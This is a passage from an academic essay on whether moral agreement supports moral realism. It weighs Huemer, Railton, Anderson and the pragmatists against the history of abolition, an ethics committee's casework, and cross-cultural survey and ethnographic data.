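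Enoch thinks the case for realism would be weaker without an argument from agreement, but would survive. His main reason for being a realist is that we cannot sincerely deliberate about what to do without assuming there are truths about it. However, he doesn't use moral truth to explain moral agreement, so his argument doesn't answer Williams's claim.

Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that people have converged on certain moral views, and that the truth of these views best explains why. He calls the views liberal, by which he means that they recognise people as moral equals, respect the dignity of individuals and oppose needless violence and coercion. He gives evidence from several areas of life:

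- In primitive societies, other people cause an estimated 10 to 30 per cent of all deaths. Murders in Europe have fallen from about 35 a year per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3.
- Slavery used to be legal in many societies and is now illegal in every country.
- In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now.
- People once admired conquerors such as Alexander the Great, and today they would more likely condemn them as aggressors.

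Huemer thinks three features of this change need explaining. It has gone in the same direction for centuries, it has affected almost every country, and the new opinions about slavery, war, torture and votes for women all fit together. He argues that natural selection could not have produced the change so quickly. American opinion about racial segregation, for example, changed within a few decades, and nobody attributes this to segregationists having fewer children. Saying that cultures changed does not explain why they changed in the same direction. If each reform had a separate cause, such as the spread of industry for the end of slavery, it would be a coincidence that all the reforms were liberal.

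Huemer thinks the history of science has followed a similar course. The Iroquois believed that a muskrat had made the continents by piling mud on a turtle's back, and the Egyptians had their own story about the origin of the earth. Astronomers in Egypt, France and Japan now give the same account of it. Moral opinions also differed widely at first and have slowly moved closer together. He adds that people's biases would not lead them to liberal views, because culture and evolution both encourage people to favour their own group, and liberals tell them not to.

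Looking for a direction in history can be misleading, though. In a dialogue in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), one character points out that Western countries spent about five hundred years acquiring colonies and have spent about fifty giving them up. Someone using Huemer's method in 1750 might have concluded that colonialism was an objective moral truth. Huemer can reply that people had admired conquerors for thousands of years, so the empires of 1750 reflected better ships rather than a new moral opinion. This seems a fair answer about colonies, but it is less convincing about plantation slavery in the Americas, which was among the most brutal social arrangements in history, yet began late and lasted for hundreds of years.

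Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that anti-realists can explain the change at least as well without appealing to moral truth. They can point to how people bring up their children, the spread of similar technologies and economies, and what people have learned from history. Some of these causes could have produced several liberal reforms at once. If schools, newspapers and factories made it easier for people without power to organise, we would expect slaves, workers, women and colonised peoples all to win concessions in the same period. The reforms would then fit together because they benefited people whom others had been able to ignore, so the pattern Huemer points to would not be a coincidence.

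### How much agreement should count

We can be more exact about what agreement shows by asking how likely it would have been if realism were true and how likely if realism were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. We multiply the odds we gave realism beforehand by this ratio to get the odds we should give it after learning that people agree:

P(R|A) / P(N|A) = [P(R) / P(N)] × [P(A|R) / P(A|N)]

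Here A is agreement, R is the view that there are objective moral facts that people have some ability to discover, and N is the view that there are none. Shared interests, power and imitation can produce agreement whether R or N is true. If R is true, people can also reach agreement by discovering moral facts.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose we initially think R and N are equally likely. Suppose also that if R is true, and the other causes would not have produced agreement, there is a 50 per cent chance that discovery would. The result then depends on how likely the other causes are to produce agreement.

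| Chance that interests, power or imitation produce agreement, P(A\|N) | Chance of agreement on realism, P(A\|R) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of realism after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 5.5 | 85% |
| 60% | 80% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 90% | 95% | 1.1 | 51% |

In the middle row, for example, the other causes produce agreement in 60 cases out of 100, and discovery produces it in half of the remaining 40, for a total of 80. Huemer argues in effect that we are in the first row, because he thinks the spread of liberal values would have been an extraordinary coincidence without moral truth. Hopster's causes would move us towards the last row. Imitation matters a lot, because if thirty countries copied their laws from two, their agreement is closer to two pieces of evidence than to thirty.

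With the same numbers, disagreement would have lowered the probability of realism to 33 per cent in every row, because the ratio then depends only on how likely people were to discover the moral facts. A realist can reduce this drop by arguing that moral facts are hard to find and that bias gets in the way. If the chance of discovery is therefore 10 per cent instead of 50, disagreement lowers the probability of realism only to 47 per cent. But agreement then raises it only to 52 per cent in the middle row.

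So realists who blame past disagreement on bias weaken the argument from present agreement, unless they can show that people have since become better at finding moral facts. Huemer says that people have overcome many of their biases, but he identifies biases partly by their illiberal results. Some of Anderson's tests for bias don't rely on those results and would provide better evidence.

### Harman's challenge and Sturgeon's reply

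Huemer says that countries abolished slavery because it was unjust. It is not obvious how the injustice itself could have caused abolition. People's *belief* that slavery was unjust certainly affected what they did, but they might have acted the same way if the belief had been false.

Gilbert Harman made this into a general challenge in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). Suppose you see some children set fire to a cat and immediately judge that it is wrong. Harman compares you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." If a proton caused the trail, that helps to explain why she thought so, and her observation therefore supports her theory. To explain your judgement, we need only mention the burning cat and your upbringing. The wrongness of the act seems to add nothing to the explanation, so your judgement is not evidence that wrongness exists.

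Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1984) that we explain things by moral facts all the time. We say that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved, and we mean that a better man would not have done it. Sturgeon applies the same test to the cat example. If the children's act had not been wrong, it would have had to differ in some other way. They might have been stroking the cat, and then you would not have judged their act wrong, so the wrongness does make a difference to your judgement.

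Harman could object that this assumes a moral theory on which the act is wrong because it hurts the cat. Sturgeon replies that the physicist also relies on a theory, about the kind of trail that protons leave. That is true, but people who believe in witches can argue in the same way that the harvest failed because of a witch's malice, and that a kinder woman would not have ruined it. Sturgeon shows that Harman cannot dismiss moral explanations without first assuming that there are no moral facts. To show that such explanations are good, a realist has to say how the moral facts produce their effects.

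### Railton's mechanism

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defends a naturalist version of realism. He accepts that we should believe in moral facts only if they help to explain our experience. He also requires that they exist whether or not we believe in them, and that they affect us in ways that can shape what we think and do.

Railton begins with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and badly wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him. This resembles Smith's account of rational agents, but Railton says that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the liquids good for him, and that his better-informed self would merely recognise this. The same facts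 allow Lonnie to learn what he needs from experience. Milk makes him feel worse, and 7-Up, which he drinks for its familiar taste, makes him feel better. After a few such trips he wants clear liquids when he is ill, perhaps without ever knowing why.

An arrangement is morally right, on Railton's account, to the extent that it would be rational from a social point of view, with full information and with the interests of everyone it affects counting equally. Societies can learn about this too, by the following mechanism:

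1. A society has an arrangement that neglects the interests of one group.
2. Members of the group fare badly. They may become discontented, work less willingly or stop respecting authority, even if they still believe that the arrangement is just.
3. Conditions change in their favour. For example, the rulers lose some of their power to repress them, or they gain resources or realise that change is possible.
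4. They protest, and others may join them.
5. To restore order or cooperation, the society gives more weight to their interests, and its norms move closer to what is socially rational.

Under the rule of equal shares per household, for example, the large families might turn up late for repairs and quarrel at the well before anyone called the rule unfair. The rule's unfairness would help to explain why they later came to believe it was unfair. Norms can also be part of ordinary explanations. Railton mentions a roof that collapsed under snow because its rafters ought to have been thicker. We understand this explanation because we know what roofs are for and what happens to roofs with thin rafters.

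The mechanism doesn't guarantee progress, and Railton gives plantation slavery as an example of how far a society can move the other way. But he thinks three broad patterns in history fit his theory. People have extended moral concern from their own tribe to larger groups and eventually to all humanity. They have come to justify norms more by their effects on human interests and less by divine commands or codes of caste and honour. And norms against violence, theft and breaking promises developed earlier and have been more stable than norms against slavery or the subordination of women. The theory leads us to expect this last pattern, because almost anyone can commit theft or be a victim of it, whereas slaveholders are unlikely to become slaves. Railton admits that his history is sketchy and one-sided.

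More seriously, the mechanism favours people who can make trouble, while Railton's standard counts everyone's interests equally. A hundred dockers who can close a harbour will win more than a hundred scattered shepherds with the same needs. Railton concedes that children and future generations cannot protest at all, and says that others must come to include these people's interests among their own. That does happen, but unrest does not explain it. At most, the mechanism explains why societies start to consider the interests of groups that can organise. It will bring societies close to Railton's standard only if nearly every group can organise or has allies who can.

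An anti-realist could agree that neglected groups protest and that their protests change norms, but still deny that counting everyone's interests equally is right. Railton thinks we should judge his definition of rightness by whether it is clear, captures what we use moral words for, and helps us build good explanations. He does not claim to prove it. He also accepts that a person with selfish aims may have no reason to do what is right, though they still ought to do it.

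His definition also changes which explanations of agreement rival moral truth. For Railton, facts about interests are part of what makes moral claims true, so shared interests are no longer the rival they were in the table. If people agree to forbid theft because it harms nearly all of them, then on his view they agree because of the moral facts. Power and imitation are still rivals. If the villagers accept a rule because a landlord forces them to, or because the next village has it, their agreement does not show that the rule serves their interests.

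### Railton and the pragmatists

Railton's theory and the pragmatists' predict much the same history. On both, norms that leave people badly off cause trouble, and people who can revise those norms do so. Both theories allow for long periods without progress. Where Railton describes neglected interests, Kitcher would mostly describe altruism failures. Evidence from history that unrest rarely leads to fairer norms would count against both theories, but it is hard to think of a discovery that would support one over the other.

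They still disagree about truth. Kitcher defines moral truth in terms of progress, whereas Railton thinks a rule that ruins people is wrong because of what it does to them, whatever anyone later comes to accept. Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, tries to combine the two by accepting Kitcher's pragmatic naturalism but arguing that we need moral realism to show how it succeeds. This is reasonable where needs are concerned. If every village that tries equal shares of water per household abandons them, the obvious explanation is that the rule leaves people thirsty. But Kitcher can also give this explanation, without adding that thirst made the rule wrong before anyone had tried to improve it.

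Dewey and Railton also differ over whether people could discover that the standard was mistaken. Under Railton's definition, we should count everyone's interests equally, and no amount of unrest could show that this aim was wrong. If the members of a village counted everyone's interests equally but came to find life there intolerable, Dewey could conclude that they should look for a better aim. Railton would first ask whether they had really served everyone's interests, since a life that people find intolerable is rarely good for them. He could also revise his definition, because he offers it as part of a theory and judges it by its usefulness. He would then be treating his standard much as Dewey treats a moral principle.

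## Historical cases of agreement reached through practice

Slavery is an obvious place to look for the kind of history that Railton and the pragmatists both predict, because people owned slaves for thousands of years and hardly anyone now defends it. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, dates the change to the nineteenth century, when the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus. She tests whether this was moral learning by looking at how people came to change their minds.

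### How Britain abolished slavery

The British case took about seventy years:

- 1760s and 1770s: Quakers in Pennsylvania decide that nobody who owns slaves may remain a member of their society. One of them, Anthony Benezet, sends antislavery pamphlets all over the colonies and England.
- 1772: In the Somerset case, an English court holds that a slaveholder may not ship a slave out of the country.
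- 1787: Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others found a society to end the slave trade. Hundreds of thousands of people sign petitions over the following decades.
- 1807: Parliament bans the trade.
- 1833: Parliament votes to end slavery in most of the colonies and to compensate the owners.
- 1834: The law takes effect, but most of the freed people have to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices".
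- 1838: Apprenticeship ends.

Public opinion only partly explains these dates. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told 80,000 Hours that changes in politics unrelated to slavery had a great deal to do with both votes in Parliament. The prime minister William Pitt died in 1806, and the short-lived government that followed included several opponents of the slave trade. In 1832 a reform of the voting system produced a Parliament less friendly to slaveholders. The campaigners had kept up their lobbying, so they could use both opportunities. Tens of thousands of enslaved people also rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and many historians think the rebellion hastened emancipation.

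### Why arguments were not enough

Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, holds that moral arguments against slavery mostly failed to persuade slaveholders in the United States. A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us, and add that if he were a slave he would want a kind master. He could believe that all people are equal before God without concluding that they should be equal on a plantation. Reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favour the abolitionists either, because many white abolitionists shared the slaveholders' racist premises and deference to the Bible. Like Nadia and Emil, each side could make its own beliefs fit together.

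Opponents of slavery also made mistakes when they reasoned about it from a distance. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) discusses the French philosopher Condorcet, who thought slavery violated human rights but wanted to end it over several decades because he feared that freeing all the slaves at once would make the economy collapse. He thought the subjection of women violated their rights too, but he wanted women to have equal rights immediately. Anderson sees bias in the difference. Citing Anderson's account, Tam adds in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that Condorcet imagined freed slaves would take revenge, yet thought their masters, whom he knew to be guilty of rape and murder, could in the meantime teach them to use freedom responsibly.

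Anderson thinks contention does more than argument to correct such biases. She uses the term for the ways people reject a rule and make it hard for others to carry on as usual, such as petitions, boycotts, strikes, escapes and revolts. These actions can also provide evidence. Slaveholders in the American South claimed that their slaves were better off than wage workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and Anderson points out that no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. This is strong evidence against the slaveholders' claim, and accepting this evidence doesn't require assuming that slavery is wrong.

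Anderson compares contention with double-blind trials, which stop researchers from seeing what they hope to see. She thinks both make conclusions more reliable without guaranteeing that they are true. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a strike favours what the strikers want, while a blind trial favours neither answer. Anderson can reply that the powerful had already biased the inquiry in their own favour, so pressure from the other side makes it fairer. That is plausible for slavery, where the imbalance was enormous. Where the imbalance is smaller, we would need some other way to tell when the pressure had gone too far.

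### What free labour was supposed to prove

After emancipation, nobody could work out by reasoning alone how former slaves and former masters would live together. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats the labour systems that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living. The people in charge mostly wanted to find out whether plantations could survive without slaves, while the workers wanted to know what freedom would be worth.

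Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rebelled in 1791, and French officials declared them free in 1793. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who came to govern the colony, needed exports to pay for an army, so he sent people back to the plantations under military discipline and gave them a share of the crop. To the freed people, freedom meant controlling their own labour, working their own land and selling what they did not need. Many left for small plots in the hills, and later rulers who tried to force them back had little lasting success. Sugar exports collapsed, but this does not show that the new farmers were worse off, because exports do not measure how well people eat.

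Jamaica's apprenticeship system was more cautious. It was meant to turn slaves into wage workers over four to six years, depending on their occupation (Griffith-Hughes 2003, *A Mighty Experiment*). The government sent paid magistrates to oversee it, and the planters received about £6 million in compensation. Planters and officials across the British West Indies worried about what would happen to the plantations. Readex's *Envisaging Freedom on the Eve of Emancipation* describes an 1833 Antigua newspaper that discussed the coming "experiment" and reported that planters universally disliked the apprenticeship plan and thought it unmanageable.

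The apprentices disliked it too. They had done the same work all their lives and saw no reason to practise it for several more years. They protested, and Britain ended the system in 1838, two years early for the field workers. Many former apprentices then left the estates wherever they could find land, which their British supporters had not planned. Abolitionists had often said that freed people would become "peasants", but *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) shows that by this they meant low-paid plantation labourers, not people with their own farms.

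After slavery ended in the United States in 1865, planters wanted to keep gang labour and overseers but replace the whip with yearly contracts. Southern legislatures passed laws that punished black people without a contract as vagrants. Freed people resisted gang labour and asked for land. Few got any, and many families became sharecroppers, who farmed a plot on their own and gave the landowner part of the harvest. Sharecropping gave them more control over their days than gang labour would have, but it left many of them in debt.

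Judged by whether freed people kept up sugar production, the result favoured the slaveholders, who had predicted that nothing would get done without slavery. Brown says they were largely right. White observers, including abolitionists, took the fall in production as a sign that black people were not ready for freedom. According to Tam's summary, Anderson thinks these observers ignored their own part in the result. The freed people had been overworked and kept poor, so they had good reason to rest, grow food and spend time with their families. They were also living by an ideal that the observers themselves professed, that a free man is his own boss.

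This fits Dewey's idea that acting on a policy can test its end as well as its means. Officials began by asking how to keep the plantations going without slaves, and the freed people's conduct gave them a reason to ask why the plantations should keep going at all. Anderson concludes that in all three countries freed people won more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them. But the experiments did not persuade every observer. Anderson claims only that the freed people partly corrected racist opinions, and a planter who cared only about sugar could still call emancipation a failure.

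Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833, before it could see how free labour would work in Jamaica, and it did not bring slavery back when sugar production fell. The Jamaican results therefore do not explain why the British came to oppose slavery. Most of the people who learned from those results what freedom required had already decided that slavery should end.

### One origin or many

If living with slavery tends to teach people that it is wrong, we would expect many societies to have learned this for themselves. Brown thinks few, if any, others did. He told 80,000 Hours that before the eighteenth century, people had challenged the enslavement of particular groups in particular places, but no organised movement had sought to abolish slavery everywhere. He thinks the British and American movement was unlikely to arise.

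The moral ideas had been available for centuries. Roman and medieval lawyers had already called slavery contrary to nature, and defended it as a custom of nations. Brown points instead to an unusual combination of circumstances:

- The Quakers had no priests who could silence dissenters, and they valued peace, simplicity and humility, all of which slavery seemed to offend.
- Many of them lived in places such as Pennsylvania, where they saw slavery every day but the economy did not depend on it. The Quakers of Barbados, where it did, never became important abolitionists.
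- In the quarrel that led to the American Revolution, British writers mocked the colonists for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists blamed British ships for bringing the slaves. Neither side wanted to free anyone, but both treated slavery as somebody's fault and no longer as the way of the world.
- Clarkson conceived of a national campaign against the slave trade and spent his life on it.

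Brown also rejects the idea that slavery would have died out because it was no longer profitable. Many economic historians now think that it was still profitable in much of the British West Indies, and he knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave it up for lack of profit. He thinks some kind of law against slavery or the slave trade became far more likely once a lasting antislavery movement existed, but he admits that nobody can prove what would have happened without one.

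A rough calculation shows why a single origin matters. Suppose that every slaveholding society had a 10 per cent chance in any century of starting a lasting movement against slavery. The chance that twenty such societies would all go two centuries without one would be 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.5 per cent. There were far more such societies, and they lasted far longer, so the chance that living with slavery would produce such a movement must have been much lower than 10 per cent a century, for most of history at least. The chance may have risen sharply once people had newspapers and cheap printing, but we can't check this by watching other societies, because after the 1780s the British example reached them too.

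A belief can start in one place and still be true. Scientific discoveries often start with one person and spread, and other scientists accept them because they can repeat the experiment. So we need to know how opposition to slavery spread. Some people heard the arguments, or the testimony of former slaves, and changed their minds. But Britain also seized slave ships and pressed other states to sign treaties, and European empires ended slavery in places they had conquered. A ruler who gave up slavery under threat from the British navy adds little to the evidence that people who think about slavery come to reject it. The worldwide consensus that Anderson describes, and that Huemer relies on, therefore includes far fewer independent judgements than countries.

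Slaves in many places resisted independently of one another. Wherever there was slavery, some tried to escape or rebel, and in Haiti they overthrew the whole system. Brown counts this as opposition to slavery, though he mostly discusses movements among people who were neither slaves nor slaveholders. But wanting to be free is different from thinking that nobody should be a slave. Brown mentions West African princes who were slave traders, were captured and shipped to the Americas as slaves, and went back to slave trading when they got home.

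Christians and Muslims also each came to hold that they should not enslave members of their own faith. So separate societies did converge, but on a norm that protected insiders. We would expect roughly this if people learn most readily from harm to those they already care about. The pragmatists' argument requires that people also learn from harm to outsiders, and the history of slavery suggests that they did so rarely and late.

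### Power or learning

Slavery may have ended because its opponents became stronger, and not because anyone learned anything. Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) includes a version of this objection. In the book, Kitcher describes progress as the result of ideal conversation, in which well-informed people represent everyone with a stake in a problem and engage with one another sympathetically. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, quotes one of the book's commentators, who says that much moral progress has come from dominated people seizing power, not from conversation.

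Anderson agrees that conversation was not enough. She says defenders of segregation in the American South were happy to talk forever. But she thinks power and learning can work together. People who can impose a rule without suffering from it have little reason to listen to those who do suffer. When a boycott or strike hurts them too, they have to find out what the others want and why. In her view, power gets people a hearing, and what they then say and do can change minds.

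Her examples show how hard it is to separate the two. During the civil rights movement, she says, northern businesses pressed southern branches of department stores to desegregate because the protests were making them look bad. A manager could do this to protect sales without changing his opinion of segregation. We can sometimes tell the difference by what happens when the pressure stops. After the last federal troops withdrew from Southern politics in 1877, Southern states took the vote from most black citizens and built a system of segregation. Losing the war had evidently not changed many former slaveholders' minds about black people. Later generations came to condemn slavery when nobody was forcing them to, which looks more like learning, though they also had no slaves to give up.

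Kellogg thinks that explanations based on conversation and those based on the seizure of power both leave out how people's habits change during a conflict. American women moved into paid work in large numbers towards the end of the First World War. This undercut the argument that they were too delicate or unfit to vote, and a constitutional amendment gave them the vote in 1920. The case is a good example of the learning that pragmatists describe, because a practice adopted for other reasons tested a claim made by opponents of women's suffrage. But the amendment also followed decades of campaigning, and we cannot tell from the dates how much the campaigning and the work each contributed.

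A successful movement may also be mistaken. In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, Anderson (2014) credits the British abolitionists with inventing the social movement, with its local committees, slogans, petitions and reports on how legislators vote. When Cushing remarks that the American gun lobby now uses the same methods, she agrees that social movements are not inherently progressive. She suggests asking whether a movement corrects the biases of the powerful, but almost every movement claims to do this. Gun owners, for example, may see themselves as ordinary citizens resisting a powerful government, and knowing who is protesting is not enough to decide whether they are right.

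Tam argues that the British campaign against the slave trade does not fit Anderson's account. Anderson says that the powerless must take part directly and on equal terms, but most of the campaigners were white Britons speaking on behalf of slaves overseas. A few former slaves did campaign in Britain, including Olaudah Equiano, whose autobiography (1789) went through many editions. Tam also thinks that many Britons already believed slavery was wrong, but a shared expectation that loyal Britons would support the trade held them back. The campaign changed this expectation by making abolition a matter of national honour.

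Brown's history supports much of this. After Britain lost its American colonies, he says, opposing slavery became a way to show virtue. It also required little sacrifice, because a person in Nottingham who signed a petition had no slaves to free. If this is right, the British who abolished the slave trade were beginning to act on a moral belief more than they were acquiring one. Anderson's account better explains what came later, when freed people in the colonies could speak and act for themselves and showed that they wanted independence rather than supervision.

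### Agreeing on cases in a committee

A much smaller example concerns the rules for medical research. In 1972 the American press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing black men with syphilis in Alabama without treating them. Congress responded in 1974 by creating the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which had eleven members and worked until 1978.

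The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked for the Commission, and the ethicist Albert Jonsen was a member. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they report that the members had very different religious and professional backgrounds but usually agreed about particular kinds of research, such as experiments on children. The members gave different reasons, however. One might object to a risky experiment because the child could not consent, and another because a child is a gift from God. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be more certain of their judgments about cases than of the principles that are supposed to justify those judgments.

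Tom Beauchamp, a staff philosopher who drafted much of the Commission's *Belmont Report*, remembered it somewhat differently. He agreed that the members often reached consensus through cases and could never have agreed on a moral theory. But he said that the transcripts show them moving back and forth between cases and principles, and that all of them, including Jonsen, firmly supported the report's three principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

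The Commission's members also disagreed about some cases. In the Commission's 1975 report on research involving fetuses, David Louisell, a law professor, dissented from recommendations that would allow some experiments of no benefit to the fetus when a woman was about to have an abortion. He thought they sacrificed innocent human life to a supposed social need. His view of the fetus led him to a different answer from the others, not just a different reason for the same answer. Like Nadia and Emil when they voted on the idle man's share, the members could agree while their outlooks favoured the same decision, but where outlooks favour different decisions, attending to the case may only make the conflict clearer.

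The Commission is also a weaker test of shared practice than emancipation was. Its members discussed experiments that other people would carry out and undergo, and few members would live with the results. It is closer to a small version of Habermas's practical discourse among people whom the government had chosen.

### What a handful of cases can establish

Historians can use cases like these to show that a mechanism exists and to check the order of events, and one well-documented case is enough for either. Slaves who escaped gave people evidence against the slaveholders' claims, and Parliament abolished slavery before it knew what would happen to sugar. A single case cannot show how often people who live under a bad norm come to correct it. For that, we would also need to know about the people who never did.

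Philosophers tend to pick slavery because nearly everyone approves of how it ended, but that makes it a poor sample. Most treatments would seem to work if researchers studied only patients who had recovered. To estimate how reliably practice corrects norms, researchers would have to choose cases by how they began, for instance by taking every society that held slaves in 1750, and count how many abandoned slavery without outside pressure. That sample would include France, which abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it again only in 1848. It would also include societies in which living with slavery had mainly taught free people not to notice it. Brown thinks this is how most of us live with things we believe are wrong, and gives the example of walking past homeless people in New York on the way to his office.

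The same caution applies to committees. In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, another varied group appointed to advise the American government, considered whether scientists should be allowed to clone human embryos for research. Its members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but split on cloning for research. Ten favoured a four-year ban, and seven favoured allowing it under regulation.

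## Surveys and field studies across cultures

Survey researchers ask their questions before anyone knows how opinion will change, so they are as likely to find growing disagreement as growing agreement. Philosophers who write about slavery, by contrast, choose a case whose outcome they already know.

### Values that drew apart

Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked adults in more than a hundred countries what they value, with a new sample in each wave. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used seven waves, ending in 2022, with answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. They chose 40 questions about values that every wave had included, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them by country. They then measured how widely the averages were spread on each question. If the spread grows over time, countries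 are diverging on that question.

The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most consistently for the questions of whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between the first and last waves it rose by 141 per cent for homosexuality and 42 per cent for obedience. All seven questions concern what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which put the individual's freedom before the demands of the group. The spread did not grow significantly faster for questions that separate religious from secular people than for other questions.

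In Australia, for example, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 per cent when the country was first surveyed to 18 per cent in the latest wave. In Pakistan, it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

Countries moved far apart on sex, death and the family, but only slightly across all 40 questions. Jackson and Medvedev also measured how far each country was from the middle of the group, and found that this distance grew by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period, on a scale from 0 to 1.

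Far fewer countries took part in the first wave than in the last, which makes the large percentages hard to interpret. To check that the survey had not simply come to include more varied countries, Jackson and Medvedev followed the same 33 countries from the 1990s to the 2010s. Values in these countries diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s, but there was no significant change after that.

### Wealth, region and timing

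Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the survey, argued that economic development changes values because people who grow up secure care less about obedience and more about expressing themselves. *Cultural values and digital gap* describes the map on which he and Welzel placed countries, with one dimension running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Inglehart expected poor countries to move across this map in the same direction as rich ones had as they grew richer, but he did not expect every country to end up in the same place. In a paper with Wayne Baker (2000), he argued that a country's religious heritage has a lasting effect on its values.

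Jackson and Medvedev's results support part of this theory. In every survey wave, countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, and wealth predicted similarity better than any other factor the study tested. Richer countries also had more unusual values than poorer ones, but this link was clear only in Europe and was not significant in Asia or Africa. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, to about $50,000. Over the same period, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

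Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike. The standardised effect of geographical closeness on similarity of values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. Pragmatists would expect something like this if neighbours face similar problems, but watching the same television and copying one another's laws could also make neighbours more alike.

Countries on the same path can grow further apart for a time if some start later than others. In an invented example, acceptance of divorce rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.8 over forty years in two countries, but the second starts thirty years after the first. The gap between them is zero at the beginning, more than 0.5 after thirty years and zero again after seventy. A researcher who stopped after thirty years would report a large divergence. Hong Kong could be a late starter. Pakistan does not look like one, because its people came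 to value obedience more. On the seven most divergent questions, average opinion in Asia and Africa hardly moved in either direction. Forty years of data are not enough to tell whether most countries are on the same path at different times or on different paths.

Jackson and Medvedev cite an earlier comparison of 18 countries that found a general shift towards the culture of rich Western countries between the 1990s and the 2010s. That shift can be compatible with the results above, because if some countries move faster than others, the average can move in that direction while the countries spread out around it.

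These results challenge Huemer's claim that liberal values have been spreading almost everywhere. The challenge is limited, because his best examples, slavery and conquest, are not among the questions on which answers diverged, and the survey covers only forty years of a change he traces over centuries. But the results count against the idea that prosperity and contact with other countries are enough to spread other liberal values.

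Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Most Swedes and Norwegians accept divorce and abortion, for example, while people in China and Ghana agree on different values. Part of this pattern may come from the scale. If a country's average is 0.95, nearly everyone must have given a similar answer, whereas an average of 0.5 is compatible with any amount of disagreement. Still, the result suggests that agreement within countries does not necessarily lead to agreement between them.

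### What nearly everyone praises

People who disagree about divorce may still share more basic values. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predict that all societies will approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, and they tested this on ethnographies, the works in which anthropologists describe the peoples they have lived among:

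1. They took 60 societies from a large archive of ethnographies. The archive's compilers had selected these societies at random within each region of the world, partly to limit the number that had influenced one another.
2. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources.
3. Two of the authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant.
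4. The three readers discussed their differences until they agreed.

Of the 962 moral judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a man for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of others.

This is an impressive result, but the coding rules made favourable judgements easy to find. Any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The readers' initial agreement was also only moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For fairness it was 0.14, because the third reader had counted sharing of every kind. On average, the readers found only 4.4 of the seven values in each society. A value may be missing only because the anthropologist wrote about something else, so nobody can tell from these texts whether all seven are present everywhere.

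*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies, including the original 60, by using a computer to count words associated with each value. For example, "give-and-take" counted towards reciprocity. The table compares the two methods on the original 60 societies.

| Behaviour | An example that counted in the hand coding | Found by hand | Predicted from word counts |
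|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | Caring for a frail relative | 78% | 88% |
| Helping one's group | Going to war to defend it | 73% | 95% |
| Reciprocity | Paying a debt | 72% | 88% |
| Bravery (the word count adds generosity) | Withstanding pain | 53% | 92% |
| Respect for superiors | Obeying those above you | 58% | 92% |
| Fairness | Dividing a disputed resource instead of fighting over it | 15% | 58% |
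| Respect for property | Not stealing, at least from your own group | 90% | 85% |

The computer found 110 of the 138 paragraphs that the readers had coded as praising help for family, but it also picked out 469 that they had not. A word count also cannot distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad", as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. Their study is therefore evidence that people in many more societies are concerned with family, debts and property. The evidence that people in different societies approve of the same behaviour still comes mainly from the first 60 societies.

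### Why shared values leave conflicts open

Curry and colleagues list avenging a relative's death as a way of helping one's family, and seeking revenge as a form of reciprocity. A man who demands the death of a killer's son in return for his own son's death would therefore count as supporting two universal values. So would a neighbour who wants to protect the killer's innocent son, if the neighbour values his own family and pays his debts. The two men agree that people should stand by their relatives but disagree about whether the boy should die.

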